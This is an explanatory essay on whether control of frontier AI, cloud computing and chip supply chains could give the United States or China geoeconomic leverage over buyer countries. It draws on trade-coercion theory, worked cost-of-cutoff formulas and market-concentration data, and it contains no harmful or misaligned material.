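# Can control of advanced AI give a country economic leverage over others?

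## Why can selling something give a country power over the buyer?

Economic leverage is the ability to get another country or firm to do something that hurts it, because refusing would hurt it more. Governments have long gained such leverage through trade and finance, and the study of this pressure is called geoeconomics. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives examples dating back to the Medici bank in Renaissance Florence. Its recent examples include American financial sanctions on Iran and Russia and Chinese threats to restrict rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need.

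Advanced AI may or may not be one of the goods that give a seller's country power over buyers. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and most other countries buy access. Just Security's opinion piece *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes a scenario in which a foreign country withholds the AI that runs a buyer's power grids, banks and hospitals, and ranks that danger above dependence on foreign oil. The warning relies on a much older claim about trade, that a buyer's need gives the seller's government power over the buyer.

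### Gains that both sides share unequally

Two countries can both gain from trade while one gains far more, relative to its size and its alternatives. The country with less to lose can then put pressure on the other by threatening to stop trading. The economist Albert Hirschman called this the influence effect in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), where he sought to explain how Germany had put economic pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War. The economist Barry Eichengreen describes a dominant state as deliberately arranging its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself.

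Bulgaria was one of Hirschman's cases. By his figures for 1938, Germany supplied about half of Bulgaria's imports and took nearly three fifths of its exports. The same shipments made up between 1 and 2 percent of Germany's trade in either direction. A break would have sent Bulgaria looking for new customers for most of what it sold abroad, while German officials would have had a minor supply problem. (Germany's hold came from buying as much as from selling. With AI the worry is almost entirely about selling.)

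Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival data on Germany's foreign exchange balances in 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. Exploitation on a massive scale generally began with military occupation. He also traced part of south-eastern Europe's earlier dependence on Germany to the collapse of the region's trade with the Soviet Union, and his adjusted figures show a regional pattern much like that of 1913. Germany may therefore have inherited much of its position rather than created it. I think Hirschman's logic still holds, because lopsided trade lets the bigger partner threaten the smaller one however the imbalance arose.

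Ritschl casts doubt on how much Germany extracted by trade alone, but currency balances record only money and goods, so they would miss a vote or an alliance that a neighbour conceded under pressure.

### When a buyer gives in

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) uses the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". In the paper's account, B goes along if meeting the demand would leave it better off than ending the relationship. Economists call what B would have without the relationship its outside option, and a threat works by making that option worse.

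Suppose that losing a foreign input would cost a country $10 billion a year, even after its firms had found whatever replacements they could. That loss is the country's dependence. If the supplier's government demands that the country drop a tax on foreign technology companies that raises $3 billion, the country will comply, because losing the tax costs less than losing the input. If the demand is instead a change of military alliance, which the country would pay $15 billion to avoid, it will refuse and accept the cutoff. The supplier can make several demands, but the country will accept them only if their combined cost is below $10 billion.

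Something close to this happened in the Suez crisis of 1956. The pound was under attack on the currency markets, and the United States threatened to withdraw its support for Britain's foreign exchange reserves. According to Clayton and colleagues, the risk of a currency crisis led the British government to pull its troops out of the canal zone. Cases as visible as Suez may be the exception. Clayton and colleagues point out in their 2026 article that the most powerful threats are never carried out if the target complies, so we can infer little about how much leverage exists from the shortage of actual cutoffs.

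The phrase "after its firms had found whatever replacements they could" matters a great deal because alternatives reduce the harm. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas after the invasion of Ukraine did less damage than they might have because China and India could buy the fuel. Dependence limits what a seller can extract, but whether the target gives in to a particular demand also depends on how much it minds complying, and a government may mind a public humiliation more than a recession. Just Security therefore overstates the case when it asserts that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage". Economists have a formula for the limit set by dependence, based mainly on how much the buyer spends on the input and how hard it is to replace.

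A supplier can also offer something new instead of threatening to take something away. The United States gave India access to commercial nuclear technology in exchange for India joining efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. If India had declined, it would have been no worse off. Access to AI could be a similar inducement, and a country that has never used a frontier model has more to gain from such an offer than to lose from a cutoff.

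### High prices and large bills are something else

Market power is the ability to charge more for a product than it costs to make. Clayton and colleagues argue that economists too often treat it as the only kind of economic power. A government with leverage over a buyer can ask for a high price, but it can also ask for a change in the law, a vote at the United Nations, or an end to business with a third country.

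Charging more for a service can reduce the political leverage it gives the seller's government. Suppose a service is worth $1 billion a year to a country and the provider charges $100 million. The country would lose $900 million of value a year in a cutoff, so the provider's government could press it for concessions worth up to that amount. If the provider raised the price to $990 million, the country would lose only $10 million in a cutoff, and the threat would be much weaker.

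The amount a country spends on an import is a poor guide to how much leverage the seller has. A country may be able to replace the foreign wine it spends heavily on within a month, while a lack of one specialised component that it spends very little on could stop a factory. A country with a large bill for foreign AI subscriptions might fairly complain about where the profits go, but it would take further evidence to show that anyone could use those subscriptions to extract a concession.

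### Cutting off and listening in

Hirschman thought mostly about pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks, where a country can have power over others with which it does little direct trade. Companies build networks for efficiency, and newcomers tend to join where most others already are, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can then use it for leverage, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains by exploiting its position in a network.

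Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and banks had no comparable alternative for moving money across borders.

A country with power over such a hub can use that power to watch others. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can see everyone else. After September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist financing. SWIFT had refused similar requests in the 1990s, but it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, where it was subject to US law.

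The other kind is the power to exclude, or the chokepoint effect. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried itself about Iran's nuclear programme, banned financial messaging services from serving targeted Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, and lifting it became a key part of the 2015 deal. Iran was under many other sanctions at the time, so the case does not show what the SWIFT ban would have achieved by itself.

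Besides owning the hub, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the company in charge. Farrell and Newman contrast SWIFT with the internet, where a large share of the world's data passed through American companies and the United States could watch much of it. But the US government had committed to keeping online business free of government control, and it had few legal means of making those companies shut other countries out. Farrell and Newman offer the two cases only as a check on whether their theory is plausible, and the theory excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers.

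They already counted cloud computing companies among the hubs. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers may be another, because it can refuse service and because its users' questions and documents pass through its machines. This is an inference from how such services work, and laws and contracts may limit what data the company keeps and who it must show that data to.

### What would have to be true of AI

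Put together, these accounts give four conditions for AI to be a source of leverage:

1. **The input matters.** Losing it would hurt the buyer's economy enough to make a real concession worthwhile.
2. **Supply is concentrated.** One country, or a few that act together, controls most of it.
3. **Substitutes are poor.** Buyers cannot turn to another supplier, an older product or their own people without a large loss.
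4. **The controller can and would withhold it.** Its government has legal authority over the suppliers, and buyers believe it would accept the cost of using that authority.

An input that meets the second and third conditions is a chokepoint. One example is the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the circuits of advanced chips. China cannot easily buy or build a close substitute, and the threat to withhold the machines is powerful only while that remains true.

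The fourth condition is that the buyer must believe the threat. A supplier that stops selling loses a customer, so the buyer may expect it to back down and see no reason to comply. Clayton and colleagues point out that a government dealing with many countries over many years may carry out a costly threat anyway, to make its next threat believable.

Most products don't meet all of these conditions. In their 2026 article, Clayton and colleagues write that most threats are not powerful and most industries are not strategic, because the country making the threat controls too little of the supply or the target can find good replacements. But they name AI, along with payment systems and information technology, as a field where economies of scale could deepen dependence. This is a prediction from theory, and they don't support it with measurements for AI.

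"AI" also covers several things that a government might withhold. An AI service depends on a long chain of inputs, often called the AI stack. Refiners supply the minerals, toolmakers such as ASML supply the machines, and chipmakers use both to produce specialised processors. Data centres house the processors and need a great deal of electricity. Their computing power, or compute, is used first to train a model and then to run it for users. Software companies build products on the model for customers such as hospitals or banks. A country can be strong at one stage and still depend on foreign suppliers at another. It may also lack control over data centres on its own territory. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, yet according to Just Security, American cloud companies, which are subject to American law, still operate key facilities.

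How quickly a cutoff would hurt a buyer depends on what the buyer holds. Users usually rent frontier models. Their software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer comes back. The provider can end access immediately by refusing requests, as happened to foreign users when a suspension took effect in June 2026. Just Security compares this to Starlink, the satellite internet service, where Elon Musk could affect the battlefield in Ukraine by switching coverage on or off.

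Chips already in the buyer's data centre ordinarily keep working after the seller's government bans further exports. The ban stops new shipments, and perhaps repairs and software updates. Downloaded models are even harder to take back. Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model without the developer's permission. No later order can retrieve the downloaded copies, so the developer can only withhold its next model.

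Just Security makes a similar distinction in energy between fuel, which a foreign government can embargo, and solar panels, which produce power for 25 to 30 years once installed. Chips and models go out of date much faster than solar panels. A buyer that owns them can keep using them if the supply suddenly stops, but it could still fall behind, and how soon that harms it depends on how fast the most advanced chips and models improve.

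## How is the strength of a supplier's leverage worked out?

A supplier's government can demand from a buyer at most what the buyer would lose by going without the supply. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) build a model on this limit in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In the model, a dominant country makes foreign firms a take-it-or-leave-it offer, demanding as much money or changed behaviour as each firm will accept. Each firm keeps only the profits it would have made without the input, and the dominant country takes the rest.

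Measuring leverage therefore means measuring the loss. When several suppliers sell different versions of the same input, as AI companies do with their models, the loss depends on how much of the buyers' spending goes to the dominant supplier, how easily buyers can switch, and what share of their total costs the input makes up.

### Working out the loss

Suppose a country's firms buy an input from one dominant foreign supplier and a few smaller ones. The dominant supplier's share of their spending on the input is *w*, and the elasticity of substitution between suppliers is *s*. If *s* is 3, a supplier whose price rises 1 percent relative to the others' sells about 3 percent less relative to them. A higher *s* means that buyers see the suppliers as more interchangeable.

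Buyers mix suppliers to get the best value, and the standard formula for what one unit of the mixed input costs them, *P*, is:

P^(1−s) = a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + …

Each *p* is a supplier's price, and each *a* reflects how much buyers value that supplier's version. A supplier's term, as a fraction of the whole sum, equals its share of the buyers' spending. Losing the dominant supplier therefore removes a fraction *w* of the sum and leaves 1 − *w* of it. Solving for the price gives:

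new P ÷ old P = (1 − w)^(−1/(s−1))

With *w* at 75 percent and *s* at 3, the effective price of the input doubles, even though none of the remaining suppliers has raised its price. The effective price rises because buyers have lost the version they liked best and get less value from the ones they had mostly passed over.

The rise in the input's price can then be converted into a rise in the buyers' total costs. If the input accounts for 5 percent of costs, and firms use less of it as its price rises so that its share stays at 5 percent, total costs are multiplied by the price ratio raised to the power 0.05. If the dominant supplier had 95 percent of the input, the price rises to about 4.5 times its original level. Since 4.5 to the power 0.05 is about 1.078, total costs rise by about 7.8 percent.

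| Dominant supplier's share of the input | Input's price multiplies by (*s* = 3) | Total costs rise by (*s* = 3) | Total costs rise by (*s* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.0 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 85% | 2.6 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 99% | 10.0 | 12.2% | 4.7% |

The 5 percent and the two values of *s* are arbitrary numbers that illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates for AI. How much AI matters to a whole economy is a separate question.

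The results are sensitive to the assumptions. Doubling the elasticity from 3 to 6 cuts the damage at 95 percent from 7.8 percent to 3.0 percent, while lowering it to 2 would raise the damage to about 16 percent. The fixed 5 percent also matters, because it means that firms use less than a quarter as much of the input when its price is 4.5 times as high. If they had to keep using the same amount, their costs would rise by about 17 percent.

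Clayton and colleagues give essentially this formula in their 2025 paper, for payment systems and for licensed technology, which is the closest of their cases to AI. Their version measures lost output rather than higher costs, and includes a term for returns to scale that makes the loss somewhat smaller. The formula works only when *s* is above 1. At or below 1, a producer who loses any one input cannot operate at all, because the inputs complement each other so strongly.

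A large economy is less exposed, all else equal, because more of its spending goes on domestic inputs that no foreign government can withhold. A low price also adds to the supplier's leverage, because buyers shift their spending towards the cheaper supplier, which raises *w*. Clayton and colleagues argue that this is why a country like China may gain by subsidising its manufactured exports, even though a seller interested only in profit would want a high price. Cheap imports also discourage other countries from producing alternatives.

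### How much a small rival changes

In the table, each extra point of control raises buyers' costs in a cutoff by more than the last. Going from 75 to 85 percent adds 1.4 percentage points to those costs, while going from 85 to 95 percent adds 2.9. The costs depend on how much supply remains outside the dominant country's control, and the step from 85 to 95 percent shrinks that remainder by two thirds, from 15 percent to 5.

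Clayton and colleagues apply this to finance in their June 2026 article. They argue that the United States would lose a disproportionate amount of power if Chinese financial services went from 1 percent of the world market to 10, and that further Chinese gains would do progressively less harm. American officials nonetheless take comfort in how tiny the Chinese share is now.

The formula supports this, but the effect is less dramatic than the article's wording suggests. Cutting the dominant supplier's share from 99 percent to 90 roughly halves the rise in costs, from 12.2 percent to 5.9. This proportion is about the same whatever the elasticity or the cost share, as long as the losses are not huge. A further cut to 80 percent only lowers the rise to 4.1 percent. Half the original leverage is still substantial, though. According to the article, a dominant country's leverage dissipates rapidly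 at 85 percent control, but in the worked example a supplier with 85 percent can still do more than 60 percent of the damage it could do with 95, which may be enough for a modest demand.

The rival also has to be willing to sell. If its government joins the ban, its share counts toward *w*, which should include everything that the threatening government and its partners can withhold. This makes a large difference in finance, where Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and the countries aligned with it often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a target uses. Using data on spending and trade, they estimate that finance is an important source of American power and that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing. They assume elasticities to get these results, but report that the finding about American finance holds across a plausible range.

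A rival supplier that is willing to step in also needs the capacity to do so. The formula assumes the buyer is too small to affect world prices, so the buyer can order as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the old price. That is reasonable for one medium-sized country. But if a dominant supplier cut off thirty countries at once, they would all be competing for the same 10 percent. With AI, the rival would need enough spare computing power to serve the new users, and even a good model gives a country little protection if there is a long queue to use it.

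### An expensive input or a missing one

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates the damage described so far, which comes through price, from the damage a buyer suffers when it cannot get an input at all. For a small price change, the effect on a product's cost is proportional to the input's share of that cost. If an input makes up 5 percent of the cost, a 10 percent rise in its price adds about 0.5 percent. If it makes up almost none, even a steep rise adds very little.

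Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal used in some chips. Gallium is a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, so a chipmaker could pay many times the usual price without much trouble. But China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply, and a chipmaker that can't get any gallium can't make the chips that need it, so it loses the value of those chips.

The formula can badly underestimate the damage from losing an essential input that makes up a small share of costs. If the input accounts for one thousandth of total costs, its supplier has 99 percent of the market and the elasticity is 3, the formula puts the damage from a cutoff at about 0.2 percent. That is right only if other producers can expand or the buyer can get by on far less. If neither is possible, the buyer's factory stops production.

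China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. Gallium was still being traded there, so some buyers were evidently getting it. China showed that it was willing to use its position as a supplier, but we can't tell from the price rise alone whether any production stopped.

Whether a buyer pays a high price or can't get the good at all depends partly on how long it has had to adjust. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* deals with the medium run, in which firms can rearrange their purchases but a country can't build a new industry. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, model the short run, in which prices stay fixed and a firm that loses a supplier asks its other suppliers for more. Those suppliers ration what they have, and some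 of the lost trade is never replaced. The inputs complement each other, so a firm that is short of coal can't make up for it with extra steel.

Simulations of a break in all trade between each pair of 80 economies, 3,160 breaks in total, show that in the median pair one country inflicts more than four times the loss it suffers. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1 percent or less. These losses come from ending a whole trading relationship, so they don't show that losing a single input, such as AI, would do as much damage. The simulations are more useful for showing how lopsided the losses can be before anyone has had time to adjust.

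An AI cutoff could plausibly go through both stages. A hospital whose software depends on one foreign model would at first be missing an input. Once its engineers had connected the software to another model, the hospital would have a substitute that was worse or more expensive. A government might give in to a demand during the first stage that it would have refused in the second.

### Why joined threats are stronger

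Suppose two countries each supply 45 percent of an input, and an independent third supplies the rest. With the same 5 percent cost share and an elasticity of 3, losing either large supplier raises a buyer's costs by about 1.5 percent. Losing both raises them by 5.9 percent, nearly twice the sum of the separate losses, because a joint ban takes away the buyer's main alternative to each supplier.

The same can happen across different inputs if one helps to replace another. A country without access to foreign models might run open-weight models on imported chips, so a government that could also withhold new chips could make that replacement harder to expand. If the two inputs are unrelated, the combined loss is roughly the sum of the separate losses. If losing each input would raise costs by 7.8 percent, losing both would raise them by about 16 percent.

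Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, emphasise that joint threats can also enforce promises that no court will enforce. Suppose a government would gain $5 billion by defaulting on a foreign loan. If the only penalty is the loss of future loans, worth $3 billion to it, it will default, and a lender who expects this won't lend. If the lender's government can also withhold manufactured goods worth another $4 billion to the borrower, defaulting would cost $7 billion, so the borrower has a reason to repay and the loan can go ahead. The paper's example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which combines loans with infrastructure and trade. The borrower gets credit it could not otherwise have had, and China can ask for political concessions in return.

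A government can also use pressure in one industry to get a concession in another. It can only ask a threatened company for things that company is able to do, but it can threaten another government with harm to a whole set of industries and ask it to change an unrelated law.

Companies can be easier targets, however. A European telecoms firm under American pressure to drop equipment from the Chinese company Huawei will consider its own switching costs, but not the effect on Huawei's position in the world, which is what interests the United States. Telecoms technology is worth more to each user when more people adopt it, so every firm that drops Huawei makes Huawei's equipment less attractive elsewhere, including in countries that the United States can't pressure directly. A demand that costs the target little may therefore be worth a great deal to the country making it. The paper calls the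 maximum private cost that the dominant country can impose on its targets "Micro-Power", and the value to that country of what the targets do "Macro-Power".

### From the buyer's loss to an actual concession

The buyer's loss is the most it would concede, and most bargains will probably fall below that. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, the supplier has all the bargaining power. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) instead assumes that the two sides split the gains from avoiding a crisis equally, so the concession equals half the difference between their losses. If a cutoff would cost the buyer $10 billion and the supplier $2 billion, the buyer concedes $4 billion rather than $10 billion. The dollars are a simplification, since the paper measures losses in political pressure. The paper also assumes a social norm against giving in to coercion, which lets leaders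 endure some shortage before they feel any pressure.

Evasion lowers the figure too. Russia seems to have kept importing many Western goods through Turkey and Central Asia. Clayton and colleagues account for this by multiplying the loss by the probability that the cutoff works. If a buyer thinks it has a 40 percent chance of getting around a ban, a threatened loss of $10 billion gives the supplier only $6 billion of leverage.

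A supplier's leverage also depends on how governments weigh losses. Bhattathiripad and Veetil define power as the ability to hurt another country more than oneself, and they measure each country's loss against the size of its economy. The same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a bigger economy, which accounts for nearly all of the link they find between a country's size and its power. By that measure, the United States has an enormous advantage over Canada. The advantage is much smaller when losses are compared in dollars, and an equal split in dollars would give the United States much less. Governments probably care more about percentages, because recessions are measured that way. But American companies that lose their Canadian customers will count their losses in dollars, and they can lobby the government.

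The political economist Jeffry Frieden (2026) makes this point, among others, in *Comment*, a response to the 2025 paper. He agrees with the paper's central idea, which he sums up as "linkage is leverage", but considers what it leaves out. An input that the target badly needs is likely to be very profitable for the companies that export it, so the most powerful threat may also face the best-organised opposition at home. A target that sees this has reason to doubt the threat. Frieden also warns that linking issues can increase the rewards for cheating as well as for cooperating, which makes the outcome of a joint threat harder to predict than the formula suggests.

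His most damaging objection is that the formula adds up a country's losses, but a country doesn't make decisions that way. If the army can block a concession and a cutoff doesn't hurt the army, the government may be unable to comply however much its businesses suffer. Frieden suggests that withholding military aid could work better in such a case, since it would hurt the people who can block the concession. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) traces this idea to a 1988 model by Kaempfer and Lowenberg, in which the political effect of sanctions depends on how the economic pressure falls on different groups. The paper contrasts their model with Drezner's 1999 model of sanctions, which treats each government as a single rational actor.

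Frieden also doubts that anyone can say how much a government values its non-economic goals. Sovereignty and national pride have no market price, and because governments bluff, their behaviour doesn't reveal how much they value either. A supplier can still calculate the loss, but it can't be sure how much a target will mind a particular demand.

The elasticity can change under pressure. Frieden's examples are polyurethane and methadone, which Nazi Germany developed to replace rubber and opium. Economists who estimate an elasticity from normal trade, when buyers have little reason to look for substitutes, could therefore overestimate the damage from a long cutoff. Buyers may also prepare before any threat arrives, and suppliers may hold back to discourage this.

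### Looking for threats that worked

If the target can guess what a powerful country wants, it may comply before anyone makes a demand, and an outsider would see only an ordinary change of policy. The cutoffs that do happen are an unrepresentative sample of the times leverage is used. In the simple version of the model, they happen because the supplier misjudged how much the target cared and asked for too much. A supplier can therefore have a great deal of leverage even if the sanctions it actually imposes often fail.

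Some cutoffs are meant to weaken the target rather than win a concession. Clayton and colleagues note that the 2022 sanctions on Russia may have been a threat that failed to deter and that the West then had to carry out, an attempt to weaken the Russian economy, or both. If their purpose was to make the war more expensive, it would be a mistake to count them simply as a failed threat.

Clayton and colleagues used large language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure, including measures that governments had threatened but not yet taken. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms responded to American controls on semiconductors by doing more of their own research and development. This is better evidence than a list of sanctions because it includes some threats that worked without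 being carried out. But it depends on what executives choose to tell investors, and it misses concessions that governments make quietly, such as giving up a tax or a vote at the United Nations.

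## Where is the supply of AI concentrated, and in which countries?

A government can threaten to withhold only the supply it controls, so estimating its leverage starts with its market share. In AI, that share varies by stage of production. American companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing, a Taiwanese company makes most advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print the chips' circuits.

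Akimitsu measured most of these stages in July 2026 on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, in percent:

- Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 percent: 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800
- Ten firms with 10 percent each: 10 × 10² = 1,000

A single supplier with the whole market gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same result, so a market at 3,800 is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. (The Hirschman in the name is the economist who studied Germany's hold over Bulgaria.)

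### From models back to minerals

No single company dominates the supply of models. Akimitsu uses data from OpenRouter, a service that sends software developers' requests to many companies' models. The largest provider had 19 percent of usage and no other reached 16 percent, which gives a concentration index of about 1,150. Cloud computing is more concentrated, with an index of 1,410, and three companies hold 63 percent of that market.

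A few companies and countries supply most of the hardware for AI. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and this stage scores 4,174 for concentration. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor into a working unit, so packaging scores 8,100. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, so lithography scores 10,000. Gallium scores 9,804 because nearly all of it comes from China.

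Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply from the models towards the raw materials. Part of that rise comes from a change of units, because the figures for models, cloud and chips count firms, while the figures for minerals count countries. A government can give orders to every firm under its laws, so the supplier's country matters for leverage at every stage. The last column below regroups Akimitsu's shares by the supplier's home country, a rough calculation that is not in the paper.

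| Stage | Leading share | HHI in Akimitsu | Rough HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | about 5,400 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three US firms) | 1,410 | at least 3,970 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
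| Gallium | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 9,804 |

Lithography is almost nine times as concentrated as model usage when concentration is measured by firm. When it is measured by country, the most concentrated stage is only about two and a half times as concentrated as the least. Hardware and minerals are still more concentrated than models and cloud computing, but models and cloud computing don't look like open markets by this measure.

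Akimitsu uses a list of frontier models to compare concentration by developer with concentration by the developer's country. The concentration index is about 500 by developer. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Customers can therefore choose among many developers, but nearly all of them are under the authority of the US or Chinese government.

The 2026 figure is shaky because it covers only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would give exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would lower it by about 340 points. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a figure of about 4,040. That is still a highly concentrated market, but the rise since 2023 is less steep than the 2026 figure implies. The counts also give a mediocre model the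 same weight as the world's best, so China's lead in releases doesn't show that its models could replace the best American ones.

The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a routing service that people presumably use to compare models or switch between them. A company that buys one chatbot for its whole staff wouldn't appear in the data. The real market is therefore probably more concentrated by firm than 1,150 implies. It may also lean less towards Chinese open-weight models, which had about two thirds of OpenRouter's usage.

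Akimitsu's paper is a single-author preprint, and many of its hardware shares are market-research estimates that change from quarter to quarter. The cloud figure measures revenue rather than computing power. Several of the concentration indices are the leader's share squared (90² is 8,100), which leaves out smaller suppliers, though they would add little when the leader's share is that high. These limitations don't change the broad ordering. For example, packaging would still be far more concentrated than cloud computing even if TSMC's share were 80 percent.

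### What the 90 percent figure counts

Commentators often say that the United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) write in *The AI Divide* that the two countries "command 90 percent of global computing power", and GZERO Media gives the same figure without citing a source.

The 90 percent figure probably comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In May 2025, by its estimate, the United States hosted about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips, and China hosted 15 percent. The only evidence that Epoch is the source is that these two shares add up to 90. The estimate counts clusters by location, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if an American company owns it. The abstract of a study of more than 500 clusters, which Human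 Progress reproduces, gives the United States the same three quarters but describes the country as "owning" them.

American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to a 2025 New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald. Researchers at Oxford examined the customer websites of nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe. They found 87 AI computing hubs run by the American companies, 39 by the Chinese companies and 6 by the European companies.

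Each hub counts once in this tally, whether it holds a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The selection of companies also excluded providers from countries such as Japan and India, and the tally misses clusters that companies build for their own use. It is therefore better evidence of where foreign customers can rent computing power than of how much each country has.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, with about a quarter belonging to Google alone. Epoch AI put the five companies' share at 63 percent in early 2024. It estimates that all Chinese companies combined owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025.

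The 15 percent figure for China is based on where known clusters are located, and the 5 percent figure from seven months later is based on who bought the chips, so the difference does not necessarily mean that China's share fell. The 5 percent figure also excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI thinks the smuggling may be significant but is too small to close much of the gap.

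The United States is a much larger supplier than China, although the 90 percent figure combines the two. Five American companies own more than ten times as much computing power as all of China's companies. Chinese companies may therefore lack the spare computing power to take on many new customers after an American cutoff, though countries with their own chips could still run Chinese open-weight models.

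The chips inside the data centres are also mostly American designs. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) gives Nvidia 86 percent of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI. This can't be a share of all AI computing power, because Epoch AI estimates that the chips Google designs for itself make up almost a fifth of the total. Google is also American, so counting its chips lowers Nvidia's share but not the country's. Within China, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

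### On whose soil and under whose law

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the Oxford study behind the count of hubs, separates three things that a single national figure combines: how much AI computing power is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

Most countries have little or no AI computing hardware on their own territory. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 132 groups of data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, and that 24 of those countries had hardware for training models. Businesses elsewhere rent computing power in other countries. The New York Times report describes Qhala, a Kenyan company building a model for African languages. Its employees do their heavy computing in the morning, while most American programmers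 are asleep and there is less traffic.

Foreign companies can own the data centres a country hosts. American companies ran 87 hubs, 63 of them outside the United States. Chinese companies ran 19 hubs outside China, and 16 of those used Nvidia chips, so even customers of Chinese providers usually depended on an American chip designer.

Epoch AI's records describe a planned campus in Abu Dhabi of up to 5 gigawatts, which would make it one of the largest in the world. The Emirati company G42 will build it, and several American companies will help operate it. In May 2025 President Trump also signed deals that gave the United Arab Emirates greater access to American chips. The campus's location is therefore a poor guide to who could interrupt its work.

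Under international law, a state may claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own citizens and companies abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined how often the second kind of authority would reach data centres outside the United States. They recorded who operated each of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries.

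American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Operators from the host country accounted for 11 percent of the total. American companies evidently run the expensive sites, which probably have the most computing power.

These numbers are rough. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before several of the largest announcements, and some of the projects may never open. The researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36 percent of the investment, so the true American share could be well above 48 percent. They also had little information on sites in China. The study is more convincing as a warning to governments that have paid for domestic data centres to protect their sovereignty. If a foreign company runs a data centre,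 a foreign government may have a legal claim on what happens there.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim over servers from control of them. The host country, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim authority over the same servers. Which country prevails depends on whether it can enforce its orders, whether the company cooperates and what treaties apply.

Europe's more basic problem is that it has too few chips, whoever owns its data centres. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, finds that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single American cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

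### Why so few suppliers

Training a frontier model is expensive upfront, but serving each additional customer costs far less. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers can recover that by charging each one $10, while a company with one million customers would need to charge $1,000. The larger company can undercut the smaller one or spend the difference on a better model.

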